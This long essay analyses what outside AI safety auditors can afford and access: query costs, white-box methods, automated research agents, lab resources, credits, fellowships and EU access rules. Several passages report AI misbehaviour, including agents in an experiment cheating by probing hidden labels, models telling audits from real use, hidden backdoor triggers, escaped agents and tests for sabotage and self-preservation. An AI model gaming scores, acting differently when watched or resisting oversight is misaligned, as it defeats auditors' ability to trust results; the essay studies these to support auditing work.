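Some argue that querying a model can reveal failures but can't rule them out. If 1,000 independent scenarios produce no failure, the true rate in scenarios of that kind could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If the price falls 13-fold, the same budget covers 13,000 scenarios, and if those also produce no failure, the limit drops to about 0.02%. But the limit applies only to that kind of scenario, and a model might misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. If the trigger were a random eight-letter string,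 trying all 209 billion possibilities at $1.50 each would cost more than $300 billion, or about $24 billion after the price fall. Auditors search more cleverly than this, but they have to know roughly what to look for.

White-box access also lets an auditor use the weights to calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, instead of guessing. Fine-tuning can reveal whether a harmful ability that the developer tried to train away is still there. Casper and colleagues also describe a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. To show that it doesn't, an auditor with only query access could do no more than collect examples in which it didn't. Finding no trace in the model's activations of whether the user was liberal or conservative would be stronger evidence that it couldn't tailor its answers this way.

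Information from outside the model can save an auditor a lot of work. Developers may spend weeks or months finding settings that fine-tune a model properly, and an auditor who doesn't have those settings has to find them from scratch. An auditor who knows what the lab has already tested can test other things.

This argument is strongest for training data and internal test results, because no amount of querying can reliably recover them. It is weaker for attacks, since much of the evidence came from image models, and Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. They also describe the methods for reading a model's internals as imperfect, and the AuditBench results two years later support this. They recommend that every audit state what access the auditors had, which would take almost no effort and which METR's reports already largely do.

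### Why labs restrict access

Labs have good reasons to refuse some requests. A developer can't take back a model's weights once someone has copied them. Usage records contain customers' private conversations and code. Anthropic restricts Mythos because people could use it to mount cyberattacks or make dangerous weapons. AISI's results make that concern more credible, since a model that can break into a hardened network for $168 would be cheap for criminals too. As inference gets cheaper, a lab has more reason to care who can use a model without safeguards.

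These reasons are strong for weights and for model versions that will help with an attack. They are weaker for summaries of training methods or the results of internal tests, where the main danger is usually that competitors would learn something. A company's right to approve a report protects its reputation as well as its secrets, and an outside reader can't tell which it is protecting.

Casper and colleagues propose ways to reduce the risks. A developer could let auditors run white-box tools through a special API while the weights stay on its own servers. It could also give them a mock version of the model and data for developing their tests, then run the finished tests on the real model. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites, under confidentiality rules like those financial auditors follow.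 The researchers argue that with such measures, auditors need not pose more risk than employees, who often move to competitors.

That comparison is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Casper and colleagues also admit that the special API is an unsolved research problem, because some combinations of internal data would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. The METR investigation shows that working at the company is practical for three trusted people, but it would be much harder for 100 groups. Even if the lab has no objection to the research, it has to provide staff time, and OpenAI's staff had to answer questions and collect data during an unusually busy period.

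### What ordinary access has found

Many important findings have not required such access. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 largely by training GPT-4o on examples of insecure code through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, which did not require access to the model's weights.

Outsiders can also develop attacks on an open model and test them on a closed one through an ordinary account. Casper and colleagues themselves report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed on open models. The first Petri demonstration also needed only a public API.

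*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it provides direct evidence about the system in question, works for any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That is harder to believe now, because Opus 4.8 could usually tell Ahlqvist and colleagues' plain audits from real use, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Usage records are the most direct way to check for this, and the lab has nearly all of them.

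A group with an ordinary public API account also cannot start testing a model until its release. AISI, by contrast, had its results on GPT-6.2 Astra before customers could use the model. A group that wants to influence whether a company releases a model therefore needs early access, however cheap tokens are.

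## Whether research agents help large groups more than small ones

A group with the right model and plenty of tokens can still take months to finish a study, because people have to decide what to test and whether to believe the results. Research agents save time only on the steps they take over, so whether they help a lab or a small group more depends on which steps were slowing each one down.

### Finding what limits a project

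Suppose one researcher needs ten weeks for a study. Six go on engineering, such as writing code and setting up experiments, and four on judgement, such as choosing the question and interpreting the results. If agents do 90% of the engineering in almost no time, 0.6 weeks of it remain and the study takes 4.6 weeks:

speed-up = 10 ÷ (6 × 0.1 + 4) ≈ 2.2

Further price cuts add little. Even if agents did all of the engineering for free, the study would still need four weeks of judgement, so it could be at most 2.5 times as fast.

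A second reviewer would help more. Suppose one of the four weeks of judgement is spent choosing the question, which one person has to do, and the other three are spent checking results, which several people can share.

| Engineering done by agents | Reviewers | Length of study | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 weeks | 1.0 |
| 90% | 1 | 4.6 weeks | 2.2 |
| 100% | 1 | 4 weeks | 2.5 |
| 90% | 2 | 3.1 weeks | 3.2 |
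| 90% | 3 | 2.6 weeks | 3.8 |

A lab with six engineers and three reviewers could do the same study in three weeks without agents, if the work divides evenly, and in 2.1 weeks with them. The lone researcher gains more from agents because the lab already had enough engineers. The lab still finishes first, but its lead shrinks from seven weeks to two and a half.

Agents can also create more work for the reviewers. If the researcher runs twice as many experiments because they are easier to run, checking them takes six weeks instead of three, and the whole study takes 7.6 weeks. It produces twice as many results but finishes only 1.3 times as fast as it did without agents.

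The experiments also need GPUs. Suppose they require 2,000 GPU-hours and the researcher has four GPUs at a university, so the experiments would take about three weeks. When the engineering took six weeks, most of them could run in the background. Now that the engineering is faster, they could add up to 2.4 weeks to the study. A group with money can avoid the wait by renting more GPUs at once. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, renting 100 GPUs for 20 hours costs $5,000, the same as renting four for three weeks. But if agents propose ten times as many experiments, the bill rises to $50,000, and cheaper tokens would not reduce it.

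To find what slows a real project most, a group can run a small pilot and record how long it spends writing code, waiting for experiments, reading results and deciding what to do next. It can then work out how much sooner the project would finish if any one of these took half as long. If faster reading would save the most time, the group should hire a reviewer before it buys more tokens.

### What two experiments with automated researchers cost to repeat

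The experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which agents scored 0.97 and human researchers 0.23, shows how much of a project agents can take over when people can measure success with a score. Training a strong model on a weaker one's labels stands in for a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one had four billion. Both came from the open-weight Qwen family, and their job was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. The score compares three accuracies on questions held back from training:

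score = (strong model trained with the method − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model reaches 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 64.6% scores 0.23, and one that gets it to 79.4% scores 0.97. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and cost $18,000, or about $22 per agent-hour.

The agents had separate workspaces but shared their findings and code. They improved much faster when the researchers gave each one a different, loosely worded direction to explore. Without these directions, most soon settled on the same few ideas. More detailed guidance seemed to hurt, since the agents did worse in earlier trials when they had to follow a fixed workflow or choose from specific ideas written in advance.

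The methods carried over only partly to other settings. The researchers tried two of them on maths and coding problems, tuning them but not otherwise changing them. The highest-scoring method worked on both, but the other worked only on maths. The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 gave no clear gain, but the researchers suspect that they extracted the large model's preferences too crudely, so the result may be weak evidence about the method.

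The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. On the maths problems they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, and on the coding problems they ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some worked out hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours. A small group that repeats the experiment therefore needs someone who can tell a good method from cheating.

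An outside group can repeat nearly all of the work. The team released its code, datasets and baseline methods, and anyone can download the Qwen models. A group with $10,000 could pay for about 450 of the 800 agent-hours. A group that only wants the method can skip the human comparison, which costs almost as much as the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days at $150 an hour cost $16,800.

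The $18,000 covers computing as well as API charges, so cheaper tokens would reduce only part of it. If API charges made up half, a 13-fold fall in token prices would bring the total down to about $9,700.

The later experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which agents trained bad behaviour out of small open models, is much cheaper to repeat. For each kind of behaviour, five agents worked for up to 48 hours. At $4 an hour each, that is at most $960 in API charges. Renting a GPU for each agent for all 48 hours would add $600 at $2.50 an hour, so a group with $10,000 could study six kinds of behaviour. The team has released its code and benchmarks.

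On average, the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours, at a total API cost of about $130 for all five. A human researcher who used the full eight hours allowed would have earned $1,200. This comparison makes the agents look better than they are, partly because their result is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

| What the group repeats | API charges | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| One behaviour in a small open model, five agents for 48 hours | $960 | $600 |
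| The experiment with nine agents by Wen and colleagues | Part of $18,000 | The rest |
| Ten behaviours in a 72-billion-parameter open model, 12 agents for a week | About $8,100 | About $40,000 |
| Ten behaviours in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 | Not possible without Anthropic | Not possible without Anthropic |

The third row is a rough estimate. Chen and colleagues ran 12 agents for a week on Qwen2.5-72B, and the estimate assumes that each agent used $4 of tokens and $20 of server time per hour. The servers then cost five times as much as the tokens, so even a large fall in API prices would save the group less than a fifth of its bill.

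In the experiment in the last row, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours testing more than 50 sets of training data on the early version of Opus 4.8. Training on the best set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, while the released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. An outside group could use Sonnet 5 the same way on an open model, but would not learn how well the method works on a frontier model that is still in training.

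### How much of a lab's research agents already lead

Labs now use agents for far more than single experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways to track this, including an estimate of the share of AI research and development that AI does. By that estimate, Claude led 26% of this work at Anthropic in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

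The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude grader rated the findings on a scale designed by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led" means the model does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but it at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

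The 26% estimate covers all of Anthropic's AI research and development, and the share for safety research could be higher or lower. Claude also rated its own contribution, so the level is less trustworthy than the rise, since a grader's bias alone would hardly explain an increase. Outside groups publish no comparable figure. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

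Anthropic also disclosed that safety research took about 6% of its research and development computing in one week of July. The company calls this figure conservative because it excludes work that improves both safety and capability, and adds that safety research often needs less computing than training does. 22V Research assumes that Anthropic sells half of its computing. If the other half of Anthropic's third-quarter spending on computing and infrastructure went on research and development, 6% of that half would be about $300 million, enough to run Wen and colleagues' experiment about 16,000 times.

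METR examined whether agents speed up Anthropic as a whole. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributes 80% of the speedup to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the speedup from continuing over the next year.

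The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, reaches a similar figure from a different starting point, Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of the job, so research output may not have risen as much. But if the new code is as good as the old, Kwa's models all imply that coding agents have at least doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

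A doubling is close to the factor of 2.2 in the ten-week example, and a small group with the same mix of work could expect a similar gain from the same agents. But if faster progress at the labs means new models arrive twice as often, an outside audit has to finish in half the time to cover the same share of a model's time on the market, so a group that becomes twice as fast would only keep up.

### Why agents may help labs more

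Labs have more of what agents need to be useful, such as compute for experiments, systems for training large models, and experienced people to check the results. If agents do little without these resources, cheaper agents will mainly help the groups that already have the resources.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, labour and computing are substitutes, so a group can make up for a shortage of GPUs with more work by agents. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra work by agents soon stops helping unless computing grows too. A common formula that gives the two inputs equal weight is:

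research output = (½ × computing^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Suppose a lab and an outside group each start with one unit of computing and one unit of labour, and agents then give each ten times as much labour. The group's computing stays the same, while the lab's grows fourfold, as Anthropic's spending on computing does in a year. The table shows the factor by which each one's research output grows. When σ is 1, output is the square root of the product of computing and labour.

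| σ | Outside group | Lab | Lab's growth relative to the group's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 | 6.7 | 1.5 |

The lab gains more in every row because only its computing grew. The difference is twice as large when the inputs are complements. With σ at 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double the outside group's output.

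Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing and labour were substitutes in their basic model, but complements in a second model, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models.

Their data come from four companies that were mainly trying to build more capable models, so neither answer applies directly to a small safety project. But the reason for the disagreement is useful, because a safety group usually knows whether its experiments have to grow. Each of Chen and colleagues' half-hour training runs would cost about $1.25 in rented GPU time. At that price, agents can replace a lot of careful planning with trial and error. The same researchers warn that harder failures may appear only when a model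 works for days. A two-day test on a $20-an-hour server would cost $960, and 150 of them would cost $144,000. A group that can afford only a few such tests gains little from an agent that can propose hundreds.

People inside and outside the labs disagree about how much labour alone can speed up progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responds to Anthropic's claim that doubling overall progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times what the company had seen. The post argues that if this means each person works 40 times faster, progress would much more than double, and guesses that a fivefold gain would be enough to double it. The 40-fold figure implies that something other than labour, most likely computing power, is holding labs back. Both figures concern AI progress in general and depend heavily on judgement.

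The argument that large groups benefit more because of their infrastructure is weaker than the argument about computing. When Chen and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time, the two that mattered were a forum where agents read one another's results and a survey of earlier research. Without the forum, the share of the safety gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, and without the survey it fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each test was a single run, so the exact figures could change. A small group can easily set up a forum and a literature survey, and the released code already includes them.

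### Why agents may help small groups more

A small group often has nobody to do the engineering, so an agent at $4 an hour can make possible a study that the group otherwise couldn't do. A lab with hundreds of engineers could do the same study anyway, and the agent only helps it finish sooner. This is the strongest argument that agents narrow the gap, and it applies best to studies of fixed size, where the lab gains little from finishing first.

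Agents may also partly replace research experience, at least when the goal is clear. Chen and colleagues found that 30 runs started from experienced safety researchers' ideas scored about the same as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving each of five agents a different human idea didn't help either. Loose directions did help in Wen and colleagues' experiment, so the result may depend on the problem. But neither experiment suggests that a group needs a famous researcher to supply detailed ideas.

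Small teams ran both experiments, with three authors on one paper and five on the other. The experiments show that a few people can direct a large amount of automated research. They are weaker evidence about small organisations, because Anthropic employed some of the researchers and supported others through its fellowship, and the teams could use Anthropic's models and systems.

METR is an independent group that benefits from agents. The three people who investigated the escaped OpenAI agents for METR used agents to go through the transcripts and files, which they could not have read in full themselves in six days. However, they had unusually high rate limits. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that AI companies also give METR tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A group without such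 support might get less from the same agents.

Data on users in general are consistent with this argument but are weak evidence about safety research. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. The value of a typical task, estimated from what freelancers charge for similar jobs, rose by about 25% over those seven months. People outside the labs are therefore giving agents more valuable work, but this doesn't show whether small teams benefit more than large ones, because employees of large companies use the same tool.

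### The judgement that agents still lack

In November 2026 Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a test of six recent models on tasks from its own research. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are nearly equal on Epoch AI's benchmark index.

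The models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt. They had trouble picking out the most important findings, and rated their own work above better work by humans. This last weakness matters most to a small group, because the cheapest way to save a reviewer's time is to have one model check another, and the bias makes those checks less reliable. Epoch AI studies trends in AI and doesn't mainly do safety experiments, so the scores may differ for an audit. But an audit also produces many results, and somebody has to choose the ones that matter.

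Models are improving at some of these decisions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The test covers one step at a time, and a model that chooses most steps well can still pursue a question that isn't worth answering.

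Agents need much less judgement when people have already built a good measure of success. Chen and colleagues gave their agents three to five benchmarks for each bad behaviour and checked that the trained models had not become worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions. When the agents worked towards a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to new tests. A small group can copy the design with several benchmarks wherever good ones exist. For a failure that nobody has measured before, it has to build the benchmarks itself, and agents may save it very little time.

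The groups that gain most from agents are therefore likely to have one or two experienced researchers and too few engineers. A group with no experienced researchers or engineers can now produce a convincing report that none of its members can check. Before relying on agents for a new kind of work, a group can have them redo a study it has already finished, then grade the result by hand. This takes little effort and shows which mistakes reviewers will need to look for.

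### What labs and governments give away

Some of the main tools for automated safety research are free, so outside groups don't have to build everything themselves. In 2024, AISI released Inspect, a general framework for running and scoring tests of language models. METR and Apollo Research have adopted it, and Petri runs on it. Inspect provides the code for connecting to different models, recording conversations and repeating failed runs, which is a large share of the engineering in a typical evaluation.

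In July 2025 Anthropic described three auditing agents. One investigates a model with a hidden flaw, one writes and runs tests for a particular behaviour, and one holds many conversations in search of anything strange. The investigator found the answer in 13% of its runs on the hidden-objective experiment that human teams had attempted earlier. Combining the findings of many investigators working in parallel raised this to 42%. Anthropic released an open version of the test-writing agent and some material on the other two, but did not release the Claude model that the agents had investigated.

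Petri followed that October. In December 2025 Anthropic released Bloom, which measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. The user describes the behaviour, and agents invent scenarios that might trigger it, run them and grade the transcripts. Anthropic published results for four behaviours, including sabotage and self-preservation, across 16 models. Petri is the better choice until a group knows which behaviour it wants to measure.

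| Tool | What outsiders can use | What stays inside | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | The whole framework | AISI's most sensitive tests | Tokens and any hosting |
| Auditing agents | An open version of one agent | The original target model | Tokens and any hosting |
| Petri | The tool and ready-made seeds | Internal code that Anthropic uses in its own audits | About $1 per plain audit before judging, in Ahlqvist and colleagues' study |
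| Bloom | The tool and published results | Unreleased models to test it on | About $150 for 100 scenarios with Claude Opus 5, or $3 with Haiku 5.5 |
| Automated researchers | Code, data and benchmarks | Production training and the early Opus 4.8 | From about $1,600 to $18,000 |

The Bloom figures are based on the assumption that each scenario uses as many tokens as a scenario in the example audit. They exclude the cost of the time spent reading the results, which would quickly exceed $3.

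Outside groups, including AISI, already use Petri in their audits. Each release of a tool like this saves every later group some engineering, which helps a team with no engineers more than a lab that had already built its own version. In the ten-week example, a tool that removes five of the six weeks of engineering saves the lone researcher five weeks and the lab with six engineers less than one week.

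Some of these free tools work better with a larger budget, though. The auditing agents improved from 13% to 42% by running many investigations at once, which a lab can afford more easily. The lab also has better material to put into the tools, such as its much larger collection of scenario descriptions.

Labs also benefit from outsiders' work with the tools. Ahlqvist and colleagues found a way to make Petri's audits more realistic, and Anthropic could use the method too, including on models that nobody else has.

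## What credits, access programmes and rules change

Free tools save engineering time, but a group may still lack money, computing power, permission or staff. Help with one rarely makes up for a lack of another. A funder can therefore achieve more by finding out what a group lacks than by looking for the most generous scheme.

### Matching the remedy to the shortage

| Shortage | How it shows | What helps | What remains |
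|---|---|---|---|
| Money for tokens | The pilot worked, but the budget runs out partway through the study | API credits, grants | Refusals, safeguards, unreleased models |
| Computing | Finished code waits for GPUs | Public computing, rented GPUs | Closed models, which outsiders can't run themselves |
| Permission | Credits go unspent while access requests wait | Access programmes, legal rules, a safe harbour | The cost of the work once it starts |
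| Staff | Transcripts pile up unread | Salaries, fellowships | Access to restricted models |

A $100,000 grant would buy an outside group 26 full audits of Claude Fable 5.2 at $3,800 each, producing about 86,000 transcripts. Having people read a tenth of them, at six minutes per transcript and $150 an hour, would cost another $129,000. If the group budgets to read one transcript in 20, each audit costs about $6,300 and the grant covers 15. The group could instead rent 40,000 GPU-hours or pay a reviewer for four months, but it could not use the grant to buy a helpful-only version of Fable.

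Unspent credits are the easiest sign of a mismatch to spot. If a group has used a tenth of its credits halfway through a project, it probably isn't short of tokens. It may be waiting for a developer to approve a less restricted model, or its only reviewer may still be reading the pilot. A funder can find out by asking when the group requested and received each thing it needs. Many credits expire, so a group that needs special permission should get it before applying for credits.

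### Credits and grants

OpenAI offers outside researchers up to $1,000 in API credits. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the credits last 12 months and work with any of the company's public models. Applicants must be currently affiliated with a university, another research organisation or a nonprofit that does research. OpenAI is especially interested in people with limited funds. It reviews applications every three months and issues credits four to six weeks after a review ends. A group that just misses one review could wait more than four months, so it makes sense to pay for a small pilot in the meantime.

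Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gives free credits for safety and alignment research, but they do not cover non-public models. In 2025 the company received thousands of applications a month and reviewed them on the first Monday of each month, according to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*. A separate programme, AI for Science, previously offered up to $20,000 for six months. Anthropic has since raised the maximum to $50,000 per project and now lets any researcher apply, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. The programme already supported computer science, so some safety projects might qualify.

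The table shows how many passes of the 1,000-scenario audit two kinds of support would pay for, at list price and with one model in all three roles. The larger amount is an Anthropic Fellow's compute funding, about $15,000 a month for four months.

| Support | With an expensive model | With a cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI credits, $1,000 | A third of a pass with GPT-6 Astra | 33 passes with GPT-6 Luna |
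| One Anthropic Fellow's computing, $60,000 | 25 passes with Claude Fable 5.2 | 2,000 passes with Claude Haiku 5.5 |

A full audit of Fable costs $3,800, so the fellow's budget covers 15. The OpenAI credits also pay for more scenarios if Astra is only the target and Luna does the rest. Each scenario then costs about $1.30, so $1,000 pays for about 770. With that many, a group is almost certain to see a behaviour that occurs in one scenario out of 45, but has only a 16% chance of seeing one that occurs in one out of 4,500.

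Applying for a small credit can also cost more than the credit is worth. If an applicant's time is worth $150 an hour, a seven-hour application costs $1,050 and might bring in $1,000. Applying makes more sense for a student with a lower hourly rate, which fits OpenAI's stated preference for people with few resources.

Large grants can pay for staff as well as tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, an international fund whose backers include governments, charities, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Its first-round grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. Recipients could also get cloud computing, API credits and regular advice from one of the institute's alignment researchers.

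The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications for 60 awards, a success rate of at most 7.5%. The awards totalled £27 million, an average of about £450,000 each. The institute planned to open another round in summer 2026, but the project's website later described a similar programme that year as unlikely. The institute still expects to run other academic grants. Its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project, according to the institute's *Grants*.

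The Alignment Project's payment terms may exclude some of the groups that most need its money. Universities, nonprofits and companies could all apply, but according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the fund pays monthly in arrears, after a group has reported on its milestones. The institute considers paying in advance only in exceptional cases. A nonprofit that spends £30,000 a month would need at least that much in the bank before its first payment. A private funder could solve this with a short-term loan, which would cost much less than a second grant.

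### Public computing

Public computing suits work on open-weight models, such as fine-tuning, reading activations or hosting a target model. The main US source is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which connects researchers with computers, data and models from government and private partners. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024. Government Executive (2026) reports that the pilot, which was due to expire in January 2026, is becoming permanent.

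NSF says the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects, with help from over 25 private partners. In September 2026, NSF set up an operations centre to run the national portal, coordinate the partners and train users. Bruch (2026) reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years to run the centre. The training could be as useful as the machines to a group that has never hosted a large model.

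The grants directory Granted AI describes two kinds of allocation under the pilot. A start-up allocation gave a project one resource for up to three months, and reviewers decided within two weeks. A research allocation lasted 12 months and required a three-page proposal. Proposals submitted by the 15th of a month received a decision by the end of the next month. A group could use a start-up allocation to measure its needs before applying for a research allocation.

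This kind of allocation can cover only part of a project's budget. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, free GPUs would have saved at most about $2,000 in GPU rental and nothing on the agents' API charges. Free GPUs save much more on work with large open models, where a single server can cost $14,400 a month.

California plans a public computing service, CalCompute, under a law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The statute, as CounselStack reproduces it, requires a publicly owned cloud platform and staff to run it and help people use it. The service can't start until the state legislature funds it. California Compute's *Official Sources*, a page from a coalition that campaigns for the service, showed no funding as of May 2026.

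A 14-member consortium has to send California's legislature a plan for CalCompute by 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* had no plan on file in August 2026. Even if the plan arrives on time, the state still has to fund and build the service, so research groups can't count on it for work in 2027.

### Fellowships

A fellowship provides both money and trained people. The Anthropic Fellows Program pays people to do safety research for four months with a mentor from the company. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025 and that over 65% have published work from their fellowship. Applicants don't need a doctorate or experience in machine learning. Fellows in the United States who started in May or July 2026 received $3,850 a week, or about $65,000 over 17 weeks. With the $60,000 for computing, each of them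 cost Anthropic around $125,000, not counting the mentor's time.

That support goes to individuals, not organisations. Fellows must work full time and, for those cohorts, needed the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. Over 35% of past fellows later joined Anthropic full time. The programme therefore adds to the supply of safety researchers, but a small nonprofit that sends its only engineer may not get that engineer back.

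OpenAI (2026) started a similar pilot, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. OpenAI gives fellows a monthly stipend, computing support, API credits and a mentor, and expects them to produce a substantial result such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. Fellows do not get access to OpenAI's internal systems.

Anthropic's fellows also work mainly with open models and public APIs, according to Anthropic's description of the 2026 cohorts, though a mentor can sometimes help them get more access. The AuditBench team, which included fellows, used conversations from a helpful-only Claude. An outside group that needs restricted access for one experiment may find it easier to work with a fellow and a mentor than to negotiate with the company alone, but the mentor, a company employee, then helps shape the study.

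### Permission

In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute, which has substantial funding and more than 100 technical staff. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites the Financial Times as reporting that British officials were concerned that American companies were becoming more protectionist. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic had said a year earlier that government researchers received models at several stages of development, including non-public configurations. A larger budget would not have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1, and its access to earlier models did not guarantee access to later ones.

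Companies can also permit research that outsiders previously couldn't do. In a pilot that Anthropic described in August 2026, teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR studied records of how people use Claude. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* says that each team chose its own questions and worked through a system designed to protect users' privacy. Anthropic released the combined data and is considering how to expand the programme. This addresses the lack of usage records better than any number of credits could, but only three groups have taken part so far, and Anthropic decides which groups join next.

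#### What the EU requires

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) goes further by committing developers to give outsiders some access. It is one way for developers to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer that signs the chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model before release, in addition to its own staff. It can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after a proper search, such as a public call open for 20 business days.

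After release, the developer must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to its reasoning text, where available. This includes access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. The developer may provide access through an API or on its own premises, and must publish the criteria it uses to choose evaluators. It may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission.

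The main weakness is that developers need to admit only an "adequate" number of evaluators. A company could approve a few established organisations and turn away a capable small team, which has no right to be admitted. The duties also apply only once a model reaches the European market, so a model that a company offers only to selected American organisations, or uses only internally, may fall outside them.

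Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The Act binds all five, so a company that didn't sign has to show compliance another way. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand information, test models itself and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of sales, 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion. The threat of such a fine is a strong incentive to comply, but the Commission first has to decide that a company broke the Act, which is harder when the standard for "adequate" access is unclear.

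#### What the American draft and the Paris Call add

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. The draft had one Republican backer in early December 2026, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. Because the evaluators would work for the government, universities and nonprofits would benefit mainly from whatever those evaluators published, unless the regulator also hired outside groups.

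In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines, and each company can decide when testing is appropriate. The call has no legal force, so an outside group can quote the promise when it asks for access but can't enforce it. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

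### A safe harbour for good-faith research

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposes protections for researchers whose tests look like misuse. Developers would promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and report problems responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts for the testing.

To guard against criminals posing as researchers, Longpre and colleagues limit the legal promise to people who follow rules on disclosure, and it wouldn't protect anyone from prosecution for a crime. Deciding which accounts to suspend is harder, because a company has only hours to judge whether a burst of harmful requests comes from an attacker. The proposal would let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, vet researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers a fair and transparent appeal. Advance vetting is better for an automated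 audit, because an appeal that succeeds after three weeks may come too late for the study.

Companies have adopted only parts of this. OpenAI tells researchers in its credit programme that its usage policy still applies to them, and that they can appeal if they think it suspended them in error. Anthropic gives recipients of AI for Science credits no exemption, even for red-teaming. Its enforcement staff act when the share of an organisation's prompts that break the rules passes a threshold, which an audit full of harmful requests could easily reach.

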